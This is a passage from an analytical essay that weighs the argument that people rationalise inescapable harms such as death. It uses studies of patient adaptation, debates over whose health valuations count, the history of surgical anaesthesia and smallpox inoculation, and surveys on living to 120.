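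This is the most direct evidence so far on whether it matters that a harm is inescapable. The patients with the worse prognosis ended up more satisfied. The researchers suggest that people put off the pain of accepting a loss while they might still avoid the loss, and that imagining a better future makes the present seem worse. Gilbert and Ebert found a milder version of this effect in students, who grew fonder of posters they could not exchange.

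But these patients were rating their satisfaction with their lives, and nobody asked them whether the colostomy had done them good. The researchers dropped a standard statement from the satisfaction scale, "If I could live my life over, I would change nothing", because it might mean something different to people who had just acquired a disability. Agreeing with that statement would have been the closest patients could come on the scale to approving of the operation. The results are evidence that people adapt better to what they cannot escape, but not that they come to praise it.

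These results are also fragile, because only 33 patients supplied ratings both at the start and after six months, and just 14 of those had a reversible opening. Another 13 patients reported by the last survey that surgeons had closed theirs, so the researchers left out their later ratings. The remaining patients with reversible openings were still waiting for surgery, and some may have been unhappy because of delays or because they were too ill for another operation. In *After Adversity Strikes*, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) studied what seem to be largely the same patients, using a broader measure that included how calm, energetic and depressed they felt. They found no significant difference between the permanent and reversible groups. Perhaps a permanent colostomy changes how people judge their lives as a whole more than how they feel from day to day.

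If the effect is real, there is less reason to think that former patients judge the condition more accurately because they no longer have it. They never had to accept living with a bag for life, so their value of 0.64 may honestly reflect a more unsettled experience.

People who regard death as certain might similarly be more content than people who hope to avoid it, but that would not make death good.

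### Colitis before and after surgery

Ulcerative colitis is a long-term inflammation of the large bowel. Surgeons can treat it by removing the colon and rectum, but patients often refuse the operation despite evidence that it might improve their lives. *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis* (2011) compares the values that three groups of 150 people gave to written descriptions of moderate colitis and of life after surgery. The patients also gave a value to their own health.

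| Group | Moderate colitis, as described | Life after surgery, as described | Own health |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without colitis | 0.92 | 0.92 | not measured |
| Patients who had not had surgery | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Patients who had had surgery | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Former patients again valued colitis lower than current patients did, but the gap was only 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the colostomy. This time, people who had never had the condition valued it slightly higher than current patients did, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that outsiders exaggerate how bad illness is.

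Both groups of patients preferred their own condition, much as the Californians preferred their own electricity service whether or not it was reliable. Those with colitis valued their own health at 0.96 and life after surgery at 0.91. Those who had been through surgery valued their own health at 0.92 and colitis at 0.86. However, each group could be right about its own case, because the two had probably not had equally severe colitis. A patient with severe colitis has more reason to accept an operation. The patients who kept their colons also valued their own health well above the description of moderate colitis, so many of them may have had a mild form.

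Patients who have had the operation can at least compare life before and after it. In *Long-term outcomes of colectomy surgery among patients with ulcerative colitis*, Brown, Gibson and colleagues (2015) found that 84 per cent reported a better quality of life than before, though most still had some impairment. Surgery lets patients escape a bad condition, and most who have it are glad they did, but patients often decline it. A patient may decline because she is afraid of surgery, so her refusal does not imply that she has come to think well of colitis.

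### Do patients exaggerate?

Patients may report being happier than they are, either because they rationalise or because they want to spare the feelings of the people who look after them. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* with 49 people whose kidneys had failed. Most such patients spend about three hours, three times a week, on a machine that filters their blood. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of similar age, sex, race and education, and gave everyone a pocket computer that beeped at random moments for a week. At each beep, people recorded their mood on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

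The patients' average mood was 0.70 and the healthy people's was 0.83. The difference was not statistically significant, and a study of this size would probably have detected a difference of 0.23. A patient who puts on a brave face for her doctor would have to do it about forty times in a week, often while alone. The patients also remembered their week accurately, while the healthy people remembered theirs as less pleasant than it had been.

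*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes further checks. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease. Half thought the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half thought it was a general survey of people in the area. Both groups reported the same satisfaction with life, so the patients were apparently not adjusting their answers to suit a medical study.

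Patients might also use the scale differently. Someone who has been desperately ill may call a day "good" that a healthy person would call mediocre. To check this, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances such as dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. Patients did not rate everything more highly, as they should have if they had become generous raters, but they still ranked their own illness as less serious than other people ranked it. Loewenstein and Ubel do report that some people shift their standards; older people, for example, mean something different by "perfect health" than young people do. But these shifts did not account for the main gap.

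Healthy people made much larger errors. Riis and colleagues asked healthy participants to imagine life on dialysis and estimate what their typical mood would be. The average answer was −0.38, so they expected to feel bad more often than good, although the patients mostly felt good. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasting. When people predict how they would feel after a misfortune, they tend to forget that they would get used to it and to dwell on the parts of life it would change.

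These errors aren't always pessimistic. Peeters and colleagues asked people who had recently lost a limb to predict their well-being three months ahead. On average they expected it to rise from 56 to 63 on a 100-point scale, but it stayed at 56. They may have already done most of their adapting and expected it to continue.

The dialysis patients made a mistake too, and it is a problem for premise 1. They estimated that their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never had kidney trouble, but healthy people actually averaged 0.83. The patients had adapted to dialysis, yet unlike the fox with his grapes, they overrated the health they could not have.

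### Contented patients who want a cure

Many patients who report ordinary levels of happiness would still give up a substantial part of their remaining lives to be well. Loewenstein and Ubel asked colostomy patients to imagine they had 120 months to live. The median patient would have given up 18 of them for a normal bowel. Other researchers found that many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years to have working kidneys.

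If people on dialysis feel about as good as anyone else, giving up half their lives for a cure seems like a terrible choice. The choice may be partly a mistake, since patients overestimate how much happier a cure would make them. But Loewenstein and Ubel think patients also care about things other than mood, such as what they are able to do. A man on dialysis may be cheerful and still mind that he cannot travel freely or eat what he likes. Measures of happiness don't capture this, for the same reason they didn't capture the malnutrition of the women Nussbaum met.

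Someone hit with the bat every week might likewise be in good spirits by the end of the year and still give up a great deal to make the blows stop. She would have adapted to the blows without praising them, as the patients in these studies seem to have done with their conditions.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that patients, like the poor people in Brandt's surveys, can see others who are better off, whereas mortals cannot. The reply is fair, but it relies on a feature of death that no study of patients can reproduce.

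*Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* reports that half of about 200 people with Crohn's disease, another inflammation of the gut, would not accept a shorter life to be rid of it. They may have had mild symptoms, or they may have thought that no improvement in health was worth dying earlier, so their answer does not show that they valued the disease.

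Loewenstein and Ubel also describe a study of how much healthy life people would give up for a better last month, with improvements such as less pain, more say in treatment and support for the family. Three quarters of the participants would give up some time, and the median for all the improvements together was 8.3 months, far longer than the month being improved. Apparently people do not value a life by adding up how pleasant each day is. A defender of mortality could cite this, since Kass's claim is about the shape of a whole life rather than mood. But the participants were choosing how to die and did not have the option of not dying.

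Healthy people's refusals are also firmer than their inaccurate forecasts would suggest. In a 2005 study, Ubel and colleagues asked people to recall good and bad events from their own lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. Afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to the quality of life of people with paraplegia or an amputated leg. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008) tested the exercise with 1,117 Americans, using time trade-offs and similar choices. The exercise did not change how much participants would sacrifice to avoid a chronic condition.

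This gives some support to premise 2, because people refused just as firmly after considering how well they would adjust. But a short exercise may not be enough to make people grasp what adapting is like. Participants who expected a condition to upset them less over time valued it more highly, so a more convincing exercise might have changed their answers.

### Whose answer should count

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both would prefer. A pig may be satisfied with its life, but it cannot compare that life with a human's. By this standard, the healthy public is not qualified to judge life with a colostomy, and an immortal who has never been mortal is not qualified to judge mortality. Yudkowsky's argument relies on asking people who have not suffered the harm,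 and Mill's rule would disqualify their answers.

Former patients have lived both with and without the condition, but so has a current patient who acquired a colostomy at fifty. The rule therefore qualifies both groups as judges, and they disagree about how bad the condition is. Both would give up time to be rid of it, so they agree that it is worse than a normal bowel, and that may be enough for Mill's purposes.

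Kahneman distrusts the public's answers for a different reason. When a healthy person values blindness by time trade-off, he thinks her answer expresses her fear of it, because she is not experiencing it. Patients are generally less afraid of a disease than people who do not have it. The public also gives too little weight to energy and vitality, which matter a great deal to people when they report on their own lives. If Kahneman is right, an immortal's refusal to become mortal might express only a fear of dying. Mortals' answers about death might also express fear, since they have not experienced it either.

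The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that experience can settle such questions. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have already become vampires, and they assure her that they love their new lives and would never go back. She can't easily rely on their enthusiasm, because becoming a vampire changes what a person cares about as well as what she knows. She could end up delighted with a life that she now has good reason to reject. A colostomy probably changes people much less. Going from a life of eighty years to an endless one might change them more, and then even someone who had tried both would judge by the values of whichever life she was in.

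Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 papers on this dispute in *Whom should we ask?* and found that each side accuses the other of much the same failings. Supporters of patients' values point out that healthy people fixate on what they would lose, and supporters of the public's values point out that patients forget what full health is like. Some supporters of the public's values give the example of a happy slave, who prefers slavery to freedom but is still harmed by slavery. Helgesson and colleagues lean towards patients, because they know their own condition better. They also reject the popular argument that the public should be asked because taxpayers fund health care. Paying for a treatment may give someone a right to help decide who gets it, but it doesn't make her a better judge of what an illness is like.

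One way to decide whether to trust a patient's valuation is to ask how she adapted. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues list kinds of adaptation in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, and *In the Literature* (2005) summarises how they sorted them. Some are good reasons to trust a patient. She may have become more skilled, switched to activities she can still do, or changed her goals. Others are reasons for suspicion, such as denying how ill she is, forgetting what health was like or lowering her expectations. The sorting is not always clear, and in the review by Helgesson and colleagues, stoicism appears both as a reason to trust patients and as a reason not to.

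The same distinctions apply to people who accept mortality. A woman who chooses a career she can complete in forty years has adjusted her activities sensibly, while a man who insists that nobody could enjoy more than eighty years may have lowered his expectations. Calm acceptance of death, like stoicism, is hard to classify as one or the other.

The philosopher Nir Eyal thinks that former patients can help to correct current ones. If life on dialysis is as good as patients report, he asks, why do they think so badly of it once they no longer need it? In *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020), he proposes to measure the bias of adapted patients by dividing current patients' values by former patients' values. For a colostomy this gives

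0.84 / 0.64 ≈ 1.31.

Researchers could then correct the values for similar conditions that nobody has recovered from. If current patients rated such a condition at 0.90, dividing by 1.31 would lower the rating to about 0.69.

Mosquera (2021) describes some counterintuitive results of the formula in *The bias of adapted patients in practice*. A ratio is awkward for mild conditions. If patients would not give up a day of life to be cured of a condition, they value living with it at 1. The same correction would lower that value to 0.76, which implies that they should be willing to give up almost a quarter of their lives for the cure.

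Menzel replied to Eyal in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility* (Menzel, 2020). He doubts that former patients are better judges than current patients. Relief at being free of the condition may make them forget how well they had adapted. They also decided to have the treatment, and people like their decisions to turn out well. Current and former patients are both open to bias, and Menzel sees no obvious reason to assume that the later opinion is more accurate.

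Menzel's second objection concerns incurable conditions. He holds that the value of a state of health is its value to the people who live in it. If a condition has no cure, there are no former patients, and correcting real people's values to match those of imaginary former patients would benefit nobody. Mortality currently has no cure, so the objection would favour accepting what contented mortals say about how their lives are going. But Menzel makes an exception for conditions whose cure might arrive within the patients' lifetimes, and the debate about death is largely about whether such a cure would be good.

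Menzel also thinks that time trade-off conflates the value of living with the value of living better, and that researchers should measure the two separately. Suppose a woman with paraplegia says that ten more years would be worth the same to her as nine years with full use of her legs. Economists would record a value of 0.9. But she has not said that her life is worth less to her than another person's life is to them, and she would probably deny it. She wants to stay alive as much as anyone does, and she also wants to walk. The bat argument needs a similar distinction, because a person can be content with a mortal life, value it fully, and still want it not to end.

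Economists have recently tried to include both viewpoints in one model. In *Making Everyone's Preferences Count* (2026), Mulligan, Baid and colleagues estimated how a representative sample of Americans value gains and losses in health from a reference point. Their approach allows for adaptation, because a person who is used to an illness has a different reference point from a healthy person. They found loss aversion about health, as others had about money. Under such a model, a patient who values her condition at 0.84 and a healthy person who values it at 0.63 may both be reporting their preferences correctly.

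But different starting points cannot explain every gap between patients and the public. As *It must be awful for them* explains, someone with a moderate illness would see a severe case as a further loss, so she might rate it even lower than a healthy person does. Instead, the people with Crohn's disease rated severe disease higher than the public did, at 0.73 compared with 0.65, and the two groups agreed about mild disease. Perhaps people who know the illness have learned that even the severe form is more bearable than it sounds.

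## Harms that were defended and then became avoidable

Occasionally an invention frees nearly everyone from a harm, much as reversing a colostomy frees one patient. Historians can then compare what people said about the harm before and after the invention.

If the bat argument is right, people should praise a harm while they are stuck with it. The praise should fade once they can get rid of the harm, because they no longer need to console themselves. Hardly anyone who has escaped should ask for it back, since Yudkowsky expects unharmed people to refuse it. This last prediction is a weak test, because people would presumably be glad to lose a harm even if they had never praised it. The earlier praise distinguishes his argument from the observation that people dislike being hurt.

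### Surgery before ether

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a young man in Boston, who only muttered while a surgeon removed a tumour from his jaw. Before then, as the surgeon Gawande (2013) recounts in *Slow Ideas*, attendants pinned down screaming patients until they fainted. Surgical pain is a good test of the bat argument because it was terrible and, before ether, nobody could do much about it.

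Yet few people seem to have praised the pain of surgery. James Young Simpson, professor of midwifery at Edinburgh and the leading advocate of chloroform, argued in *Anaesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, Etc* (1849) that patients had endured it only because they thought it unavoidable. He quoted Galen, the ancient physician, who called pain useless to the person in pain. The London surgeon William Cheselden, who cut bladder stones out of more than two hundred patients at one hospital, felt sick before operating at the thought of the pain he was about to cause. KFF Health News quotes a patient who described amputation without anaesthesia as "the sense of desertion by God and man".

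Simpson was a partisan, and his claim that his opponents' arguments for pain were new made them look worse. But surgeons' behaviour supports the claim. They had worked hard to operate faster so that patients would suffer for less time, which would be odd if they had thought the suffering did good. Some leading surgeons had also dismissed painless surgery as impossible, according to Zuck (2007), a historian of anaesthesia. These surgeons thought they couldn't prevent pain, but they didn't say that preventing it would be undesirable.

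This evidence has gaps. Donnelley (1998), in *Power and mysticism in the introduction of anesthesia in nineteenth century America*, points out that people had often dealt with pain through their families and religious leaders, so medical books may miss much of what they told each other. Some Christians had praised suffering in general. According to *Scotch Physicians and Surgeons*, a later account of Simpson's opponents, most people had by then abandoned the "mediaeval idea" that suffering is meritorious in itself. Admiring someone who bears pain well is different from thinking the pain is good for her, but the two are easy to confuse at a bedside.

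Infection is a better example of an inescapable harm that people approved of. Gawande notes that wounds filled with pus so often that surgeons thought it was a necessary part of healing. But they may not have been consoling themselves. If nearly every patient who recovers has had pus in the wound, a surgeon can honestly conclude that it helps.

### Meigs against Simpson

Some doctors defended surgical pain within months of ether's arrival. In 1847 Bransby Cooper, a surgeon at Guy's Hospital in London, said that pain prepared injured tissue to repair itself and that he was averse to preventing it. A surgeon in Colchester argued that pain's good effects on the body amply made up for the suffering. The French physiologist François Magendie called suffering a trivial matter. James Syme, a professor in Edinburgh, reported that in many of the most severe operations he had seen, the pain was "nowise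 unbearable".

The fullest defence came from Charles Meigs, professor of obstetrics at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia, in a letter to Simpson about childbirth. Meigs called a labour pain "a most desirable, salutary, and conservative manifestation of life-force". He thought it was part of the healthy working of the body. He also thought it was useful to doctors. A doctor inserting forceps could ask "Does it hurt you?", and Meigs rated the answer above a thousand rules for judging whether the forceps were in the right place.

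Simpson replied that a doctor who uses forceps ought to know the anatomy. He had also checked the midwifery textbook Meigs had published a few years earlier, which gave detailed instructions for using forceps but did not mention this supposedly best guide, so Simpson called the idea an "afterthought". Elsewhere Meigs had written that there was no name for the pains of childbirth except agony. He could consistently have thought them both agonising and useful, but the omission counts against him. It also counts against the bat argument, because Meigs apparently found this merit in the pain only after doctors had learned to remove it.

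Simpson answered the claim that labour pains are beneficial by distinguishing the contractions of the womb, which push the baby out, from the pain. He said that chloroform, properly used, removed the pain and left the contractions. Experience could test this, and so answer Yudkowsky's question of whether people could get the benefit without the harm. Simpson was less careful when he argued that pain itself was dangerous. He cited figures from a Dublin hospital, where about 1 woman in 320 died after a labour of up to two hours, compared with 1 in 6 after more than thirty-six hours. But an obstructed labour is both longer and more dangerous, so these figures do not show that the pain killed anyone.

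Simpson also mocked the idea that the pain was natural. Fatigue is natural too, he wrote, so Meigs ought to walk from Philadelphia to New York instead of taking the train. He added that disease and death are among the most certain conditions of human life, so Meigs's principle would require doctors to give up medicine.

Meigs had one argument that did not depend on pain being good. If he gave chloroform to a thousand women and it killed one, he said, he would wear sackcloth and ashes for the rest of his days. For a woman who could otherwise expect to live another forty years, a risk of 1 in 1,000 costs on average

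40 × 365 / 1,000 ≈ 15 days.

Many women would give up fifteen days of life to avoid an agonising labour, but a woman could reasonably refuse, especially if she had children to raise. Childbirth already killed about 1 mother in 170 in England and Wales at the time, so the extra risk in Meigs's example was moderate.

Neither man would ever experience childbirth, and most of the surgeons who praised pain were describing other people's. They are therefore a poor match for Yudkowsky's victims, who are hit themselves. If anything, the surgeons had a different motive, since a man who has spent thirty years hurting people for their own good may not want to hear that he can now stop. Death differs from surgery here because everyone who praises it will also die.

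### Weighing pain against risk

Many doctors who withheld anaesthesia saw no merit in pain. In *Philadelphia County Medical Society*, the record of a debate in April 1852, one speaker called pain "invariably an evil" but thought it sometimes better to let a patient suffer briefly than to make her unconscious. He had seen reports of one death after another from the new drugs. The city's Pennsylvania Hospital had never used them, which surprised the editor who reprinted *Discussion on Anæsthesia* for readers in Buffalo.

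The historian Martin Pernick explains in *The calculus of suffering in nineteenth-century surgery* (1983) that American doctors had trained in a tradition that opposed relieving pain if doing so put life at any risk. Anaesthesia, new statistics on the safety of drugs, and public complaints about callous doctors encouraged a school of medicine that let doctors weigh the risk against the suffering.

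Surgeons struck this balance differently for different patients. In a summary of Pernick's book *A Calculus of Suffering*, Coulehan (1998) describes a widespread belief that women felt more pain than men, white people more than black people and Native Americans, and the rich more than the poor. Hospital records suggest that surgeons acted on this belief when they chose whom to anaesthetise. They also thought anaesthetic was more necessary for an amputation than for a natural birth. Despite his compassion, Simpson shared some of these beliefs and wrote that black women seemed to suffer comparatively little in labour.

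A surgeon who believed that a poor man would feel little pain could leave him awake during an operation without also believing that the pain would do him good. Some of the doctors Pernick describes did argue that pain made people stronger, as the philosophers in Yudkowsky's companion essay say of the bat. But if most reluctance to use anaesthesia came from fear of the drugs and from underestimating other people's pain, very little of it was the kind of rationalisation Yudkowsky describes.

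### How quickly the praise faded

Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December 1846, and it had reached most regions of the world by the following June. Gawande writes that virtually every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia within seven years. By 1851, Skey's *Results of the Use of Chloroform in Nine Thousand Cases* had reported on the drug's use at a single London hospital. Union surgeons used anaesthetics in more than 80,000 operations during the American Civil War, according to the National Museum of Health and Medicine's *To Bind Up the Nation's Wounds*.

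Even after anaesthesia was adopted, it was not used for everyone. Zuck cites the surgeon Joseph Lister, who complained in 1862 that it was hardly used in parts of the United Kingdom for fear of deaths. Patients were nervous too. In December 1846, when almost nobody in England had been under ether, a man refused to let the London dentist James Robinson give it to him because he had heard that Robinson put people to sleep and then took out all their teeth.

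Farr (1980), in *Early opposition to obstetric anaesthesia*, found that the opposition lasted less than fifteen years and came mostly from a desire to keep the sensation of pain, which was seen as necessary for survival or useful for diagnosis. That is a fairly quick change of mind for a profession, and it fits the prediction that praise for a harm fades once people can avoid it. But people can also drop an argument because it has turned out to be wrong. Cooper's theory that pain was necessary for repair was hard to believe once thousands of patients had healed well after painless operations, whatever had led him to it.

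Surgeons also adopted anaesthesia partly because it made their work easier. Gawande compares it with Lister's antiseptics, which saved many lives but took a generation to become routine. Ether gave surgeons a quiet patient and plenty of time, while carbolic acid, Lister's antiseptic, burned their hands. If surgeons had found ether a nuisance, they might have gone on defending pain for much longer.

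In childbirth the change was slower. Dodson complained in *Obstetric Anæsthesia* (1888) that after four decades and thousands of successful cases, doctors and the public still thought anaesthesia in labour was only for exceptional circumstances. The obstetricians Dodson admired had recommended it for ordinary labours too. So women were still being left in pain well after men like Meigs had stopped praising it.

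### The clergy who hardly objected

In the popular version of this history, churchmen fought anaesthesia in childbirth because God had told Eve that she would bring forth children in sorrow. The story dates back to at least 1879, when *Religion and Chloroform*, a short notice, reported a London lecture in which the speaker told it, along with Simpson's reply that God had put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib. Gawande repeats the story, and *Doctor James Young Simpson, Rabbi Abraham De Sola* (1996), by the plastic surgeon Cohen, describes a religious "furor".

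Farr calls the religious opposition a myth created by historians. He found plenty of medical and moral objections from the time, but almost no genuine religious ones. Simpson published a pamphlet answering religious objections in December 1847, and later writers apparently assumed that he was responding to actual attacks.

The myth has some basis. An obstetrician in Dublin wrote to Simpson that the Almighty had, "most wisely we cannot doubt", allotted pain to natural labour. BLTC Research, a group that campaigns to abolish suffering, quotes an 1856 passage in which Meigs wrote of natural forces that "the Divinity has ordained us to enjoy or to suffer". Doctors in Edinburgh's maternity hospital gave anaesthesia markedly more often in the eleven months after Simpson's pamphlet than in the eleven before. Perhaps he had calmed some religious doubts, although chloroform had also become available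 about six weeks before the pamphlet. Still, Farr's finding deprives the bat argument of its most convenient example, a whole church inventing reasons for women to suffer. Even the verse about Eve describes her pain as a punishment, which makes sense only if pain is bad.

### Women who decline the epidural

Hardly anyone now asks a surgeon to operate without an anaesthetic, but some women who could have an epidural (an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body) choose to give birth without one. *A short history of Obstetric Anaesthesia* (Whitfield, 1992) covers the subject from ancient times to the controversy over natural childbirth. That movement owes much to the British obstetrician Grantly Dick-Read, who argued in the 1930s that fear made labour much more painful than necessary. He offered women another way to reduce the pain, so he was hardly defending it as Meigs had.

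Women who decline pain relief in labour today give various reasons. Some want to walk about, some distrust needles, and others want to feel that they managed by themselves. The first two groups would presumably accept a perfect painkiller, so they put up with the pain for the sake of something else. The third group might refuse even that, much as a climber refuses a lift to the summit.

Her choice to give birth without pain relief is an exception to the prediction that nobody wants a harm back. It is hard to explain as sour grapes, since relief is available to her. Elster's test was whether a preference reverses when the options change, and hers has not. Her choice is less informative if other people pressed her to give birth "naturally", but there is no reason to assume this of every woman who makes it.

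A woman who declines an epidural may value the pain of labor, or value enduring it, but that doesn't make Meigs right. He praised the pain on behalf of all women, while she is judging only her own case and can still change her mind during labor. A defender of mortality who followed her example could claim only that some people may reasonably choose a limited life when they have an alternative, which is a much weaker claim than Kass makes.

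### Keeping smallpox

Simpson thought the arguments for pain resembled earlier arguments against smallpox inoculation. In the eighteenth century, smallpox killed at least one in every six to eight people who caught it. Inoculation, which meant deliberately giving someone a mild case, killed about one in three or four hundred. In 1722 the clergyman Edmund Massey preached against it in London, warning that if people became healthier they would probably become less righteous. Two years later another opponent, Howgrave, wrote that smallpox caught naturally "very rarely affects life" in people with good constitutions.

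Massey's sermon is the closest example in this history to modern praise of death. He argued that smallpox, though it killed people, had a moral benefit, and he concluded that they should not try to escape it. Nobody has proposed bringing smallpox back to improve public morals, which suggests he was wrong. But he too made his argument only after inoculation had given people a way to avoid the harm.

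Critics in the 1720s had attacked inoculation as a dangerous novelty. Vaccination with cowpox, a newer method, was even safer, but by 1805 its opponents were defending inoculation as the trusted old way. Dr Rowley called inoculation "safe, mild, and certain" and claimed that vaccination had given a boy the face of an ox.

Rationalising an inescapable harm cannot explain this, because nobody in 1805 had to rely on inoculation. A preference for existing practice explains it better. Practitioners had also become better at inoculating, as one of the anti-vaccinists pointed out, so some of the later confidence in inoculation was reasonable.

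### Periods as a test

Menstruation is a better test than surgery in one respect, because the pain comes back regularly, like the bat. The LessWrong post of December 2010 found little praise of it. Commenters pointed to the pill, the comparison with men, and how much severity varies, since women with mild periods have little pain to rationalize and those with terrible ones can see that others suffer less.

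One commenter noted that the explanation about the pill could be tested. If women stopped praising periods because they could avoid them, praise should have been more common before the pill arrived in 1960. Another thought most arguments in favour of periods dated from after the pill, and a third replied that nobody had any reason to discuss the matter earlier, but none of them offered much historical evidence.

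For most of history, women could not escape menstruation or the pain it can cause, yet people seem, on the whole, to have called it unclean rather than praised it. Scientific American's *What Is the Point of a Period?* (2019) describes taboos that made women sleep in separate huts, and a paediatrician in Vienna who concluded in 1920 that menstrual blood contained a poison. In the article, the psychologist Tomi-Ann Roberts says that attitudes to menstruation are still "overwhelmingly negative". This history counts against a general rule that people praise harms they cannot escape, though many of the taboos may express men's opinions more than women's.

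Having monthly periods for decades is also fairly new. In the 1980s, the average woman among the Dogon, a farming people in Mali, had about 100 periods in her life because she spent years pregnant or breastfeeding. An American woman can have as many as 400. If a society needs generations to develop consoling stories about a harm, women in rich countries have not had long to develop them about so many periods.

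Women can now suppress their periods by skipping the placebo pills in a packet of contraceptives, which British guidelines approved in 2019. Researchers in Vancouver interviewed six women who had done this and six who had not. The first group mentioned convenience, less pain and feeling better about their bodies. Women in the second group were worried about their health, disliked drugs in general, or did not want to alter a natural cycle. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each choice is. Only the wish to keep a natural cycle resembles a defence of periods themselves. The worries about health are similar to the Philadelphia surgeons' worries about chloroform, and they have some basis. Research reported by Scientific American found that some pills expose women to four times as much progestin, a synthetic hormone, as the progesterone their bodies would produce.

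One commenter had heard women say that they could stop their periods but liked knowing that their bodies were working. That information is a real benefit, of the same kind that Meigs claimed for the pain of forceps. Whether it justifies the discomfort depends on whether a woman has an easier way to get it.

### Why defences come late

In surgery, childbirth and smallpox, the recorded defences of the harm mostly appear when someone offers to remove it. One explanation is that people had approved of the harm all along but had no reason to say so. Donnelley suggests something like this when she describes how anaesthesia forced American doctors to debate the nature and purpose of pain, a debate they had previously been able to avoid.

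The other explanation is that people defend the harm because they resist the change. A surgeon who has never thought pain useful hears about ether, distrusts it, and then looks for reasons to reject it. Drivers in Laurin and colleagues' study reacted similarly when they valued using their phones more if a ban might still fail.

Evidence from before the invention can help decide between these explanations. If surgeons had silently approved of pain, their textbooks, letters or treatment of patients should show traces of that approval. Simpson found no trace of the forceps rule in Meigs's textbook, and Cheselden's nausea is hard to reconcile with silent approval. For surgical pain, resistance to change therefore seems the better explanation, though this conclusion relies heavily on examples that Simpson selected.

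Neither explanation quite fits Yudkowsky's argument. These defenders mostly spoke once somebody could remove the harm, whereas the people in his thought experiment praise the bat while they are stuck with it. In this respect, death is a better example of his argument than the history of medicine. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote in the first century BC, with no prospect of a cure for death, that the old must die to make room for the young. A dislike of new medicine cannot explain his opinion, so the explanation has to be that it consoled him or that he had good reasons for it.

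### The defenders who won

The record is also biased toward defenders who turned out to be wrong, and reading more of it would not correct this. Meigs and Massey are remembered because they lost. When people defend something against a reformer and turn out to be right, later generations seldom call the thing a harm, and they mostly forget the reformer's proposal.

Historical examples can mislead if historians remember mistaken defences more often than sound ones. For example, suppose that people have defended 100 conditions against removal, and that 50 of these were bad and 50 were worth keeping. If historians remember 80 per cent of the mistaken defences and 20 per cent of the sound ones, they will remember 40 mistaken defences and 10 sound ones. A reader of their books would conclude that defenders of the existing state are wrong four times out of five, when they are wrong half the time.

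In the case of childbirth, by contrast, those who said that ordinary labour was better than "twilight sleep" had a point. American women campaigned in the 1910s for this mixture of morphine and scopolamine, which left mothers with no memory of labour. Many of them still screamed and thrashed, so nurses tied them down, and the drugs could also slow the baby's breathing. Doctors eventually stopped using it.

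Simpson's opponents were partly right. *John Snow's Practice of Obstetric Anesthesia* notes that sceptical colleagues asked for proof when Simpson claimed chloroform made childbirth safer, and that his first paper described only six patients. The surgeon in Colchester was also right to call pain our great safeguard under ordinary circumstances, since people born unable to feel it often injure themselves without noticing. But he wrongly applied this to surgery, where the patient has no reason to pull away from the knife.

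Someone who compares defenders of death to Meigs is choosing one precedent from a list already selected with hindsight. To use the comparison fairly, she would have to explain why death is more like surgical pain, which does the patient no good, than like the pain that makes a child take her hand off a stove.

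## What people say about longer life

Pollsters have asked many thousands of people how long they would like to live, though there is no immortal to ask whether she would agree to die. If premise 1 of the bat argument is right, most respondents should be content with about the length of life they expect, and should find reasons to turn down more.

### An offer of 120 years

The best-known survey is Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013). In the spring of that year, interviewers told 2,012 Americans by telephone that new treatments might slow ageing and let the average person live "decades longer, to at least 120 years old". Thirty-eight per cent said they personally would want these treatments and 56 per cent said they would not, but 68 per cent thought that most people would want them.

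These answers conflict. If the respondents described their own wishes correctly, most people would not want the treatments. Either they misjudged what others want, or some of them wanted the extra years and were reluctant to say so. The second explanation would support Yudkowsky's conclusion but not his account of the psychology, because those respondents would be saying what is respectable about death without having convinced themselves of it.

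Earlier in the interview, before mentioning the treatments, Pew asked a larger group of 4,006 people how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90, about 11 years more than American life expectancy at the time. Only 9 per cent named an age above 100. So at least three quarters of the people who said they wanted treatments to reach 120 must have named a lower age, or no age at all, a few minutes before. They probably took the earlier question to be about ordinary ageing.

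People who thought the treatments were likely to arrive were also more likely to want them. Among those who wanted them, 39 per cent expected the average American to live to 120 by 2050, compared with 16 per cent of those who did not. This means roughly 60 per cent of the people who expected longer lives wanted the treatments, compared with about a third of the people who didn't. This fits Laurin and colleagues' experiments, in which people resisted a restriction more when they thought it might fail. But people also tend to expect what they hope for, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

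Turning down a treatment is different from praising death. Pew asked whether the treatments would be good or bad for society, and 51 per cent said bad and 41 per cent good, but it did not ask whether death was a good thing. Someone could answer "bad" because she expects overcrowding, without seeing any merit in dying.

### Guaranteed health

Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, suspected that people turn down longer lives because they imagine extra decades of frailty. They asked 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. Each person chose under three conditions: staying young in mind and body, in mind only, or in body only.

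If mind and body both stayed young, 797 people chose to live to 120 or longer, including 423 who wanted no limit. Under the other conditions, 653 people chose to live to 85, but 70 per cent of them switched to 120 or longer if they could keep both mind and body young.

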